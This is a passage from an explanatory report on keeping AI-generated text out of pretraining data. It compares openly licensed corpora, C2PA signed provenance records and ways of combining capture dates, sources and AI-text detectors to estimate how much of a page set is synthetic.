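Well-maintained sites are also becoming harder to crawl. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older web corpus, and that another rule blocks 5% of it completely, with the best sources affected most. A developer can buy a licence to such text or pay people to write more. A contract can require human authorship, but the buyer still has to trust the writers. Cost also limits how much text a developer can commission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying even a low wage to the people who wrote existing pretraining data would cost billions of dollars.

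Digitising old books and newspapers adds human text without these doubts, and books seem especially useful. When Longpre and colleagues removed books, which made up 7% of a mixed corpus, average performance on 27 question-answering datasets fell by 2.7%. Removing Common Crawl pages (27% of the corpus) reduced it by 4.8%, while removing academic papers (13%) made almost no difference. A curator who replaces the general web with a few respectable sources could therefore lose more performance than the size of those sources suggests, because the web covers so many subjects.

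Several projects have built corpora from documented sources, mainly to avoid copyright problems:

| Corpus | Size | Policy on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources | Avoids text generated by language models |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Excludes machine translation, but a model corrects some scanned text |
| MixtureVitae | 211 billion tokens | Deliberately includes synthetic text |

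The Common Pile includes research papers, code, court decisions, books and forum discussions. To collect openly licensed web pages, its developers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets.

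Kandpal and colleagues avoid model-generated text in their corpus because it isn't clear whether anyone can validly put an open licence on such text. This rule keeps out datasets that are known to be synthetic, but not a forum answer from 2024 that a user copied from a chatbot. They collected the corpus in late 2024 and acknowledge that unwanted material may have got in. The corpus also includes transcripts of human speech from 1.1 million YouTube videos, produced with OpenAI's Whisper.

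The Common Pile paper describes licence laundering, in which someone republishes another person's work under a false licence. To avoid this, the dataset leaves out sources whose licence information may not come from the copyright holder. Authorship can be misstated in the same way, because a record that names an author is only as reliable as whoever filled it in.

Common Corpus has more old text and more languages. Much of it comes from digitised books and periodicals, some from the 18th century or earlier. The records for its cultural collection include each document's year, so a curator can apply a cut-off date there. Less than 2% of its pages overlap with FineWeb's top 1,000 sites, so it would add mostly new material to a web corpus.

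Scanning old pages produces errors, and Langlais and colleagues correct them with a program built on Llama 3. They report that it rarely changes correct words but can act more like a rewriting tool on badly damaged text. A book from 1850 can therefore reach the training corpus with some sentences that a model wrote in 2024. A curator could avoid this by keeping the uncorrected scan or leaving out the worst-damaged pages.

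A well-documented corpus can include AI-written text. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic instructions and worked reasoning, which openly licensed models generated from openly licensed material. In the paper's tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture clearly outperformed the same model trained on Common Corpus or the Common Pile. The benefit may come partly from the question-and-answer format, as with other deliberately generated synthetic text. For a curator, the important difference from a web crawl is that the synthetic parts are documented.

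Size is the main limitation. Common Corpus has 6% to 14% as many tokens as recent large models train on, and its developers say that, on its own, it is big enough only for small models. Larger developers could use these collections as a trusted core, but would still need the web for most of their text.

### What a signed record of origin can prove

A publisher can also attach a signed record to new text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a technical standard for this. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the record contains statements about the text, such as who published it or what software produced it. A program packages these statements into a claim and signs it with the publisher's digital credential. If someone later changes the text or the statements, the signature no longer matches.

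A valid signature shows that the credential's holder vouched for this exact text, but it doesn't show who wrote it. A person can sign a chatbot's article as their own, and the signature will still be valid. The signature is useful only if the curator trusts the signer, so it works much like a list of trusted sites. Its advantage is that, unlike a web address, it stays with an article when another site republishes it.

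A signed record can also include a time-stamp from a trusted service. C2PA describes this as "proof of existence" at a given time, so it serves the same purpose as an archive's capture date, without the wait for a crawler. A time-stamp from 2026 can't show whether a person or a model wrote the text, but it will rule out any model built later as the author.

*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is a software library that can store these records in a web page as invisible characters, in a comment block or in the page's code. The invisible characters can survive copying and pasting. But the records may not survive a pretraining pipeline, because pipelines strip out page code and often clean up unusual characters. A curator would have to check the signatures on the raw pages before extracting the text.

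A missing record doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a page. Nearly everything people have written so far is unsigned, so a filter that required signatures would remove almost all human-written web text.

### Combining dates, sources and detectors

Date and source give a curator a starting estimate of how likely a page is to be synthetic, and a detector can then update it. In terms of odds (the chance that the page is synthetic divided by the chance that it isn't), the rule is:

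odds after a flag = odds before × catch rate / false-flag rate

With Open Pangram's rates for English pages, 72% and 4.5%, a flag multiplies the odds by 16. If the detector doesn't flag the page, the odds shrink to 0.28/0.955, or about 29% of what they were. Applying the same error rates to three kinds of page gives:

| Page | Synthetic share before the check | Flagged pages that are synthetic | Synthetic share of the pages left |
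|---|---|---|---|
| .com page from August 2026 | 29.5% | 87% | 10.9% |
| .gov page from August 2026 | 5.8% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Archived in 2019 | 0.5% | 7% | 0.15% |

*dendro lowbackground* assumes that 0.5% of texts from around 2019 are AI-written. Nearly every flag on captures that old is a mistake, so a curator should keep the pages without running the detector. On .gov pages, half the flags would be mistakes, which is a reason to set a stricter threshold there or down-weight flagged pages instead of deleting them. On .com pages, the curator can trust the flags more but needs a higher catch rate, because the detector misses so much AI-written text.

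Capture dates can also reduce false flags on newer pages. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors, one for each model version, together flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. GPT-5 can't have written a page that Common Crawl captured in 2023, so a curator could skip the GPT-5 detector for that page and would need to run all 23 only on the newest pages.

Old captures can also be used to set a separate threshold for each large site, so that at most 1% of its pages from before 2022 are flagged. This would help reduce false flags caused by page templates, as long as the site still uses a similar template. Measuring such a low rate takes several hundred old pages, and the less central sites in Visokay and colleagues' samples typically had between 9 and 28 pages each, so small sites would have to share a threshold with others of the same language and type.

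Collecting old text for such purposes is feasible. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* describes a collection of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including papers, Reddit posts and fiction, limited to text from December 2022 or earlier wherever the source allowed.

However, a detector trained on old human text and new machine text could learn to recognise new topics instead of machine writing. It would then flag a person's article about an event in 2026 because none of its human examples mention such recent events. Matched pairs of human and machine texts, like those of Thai and colleagues, reduce this risk because the texts in each pair cover similar subjects.

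The threshold can still become outdated. Thomas and colleagues found that web documents had been growing longer and changing in topic and grammar since well before 2022, so human-written pages from 2026 may score differently from those of 2019. A curator can check this with a small set of recent texts that people wrote under supervision, or whose drafts show how the writing developed. Collecting enough of these texts to fill a training corpus would be too expensive, but a few thousand would show whether the false-flag rate has changed much.
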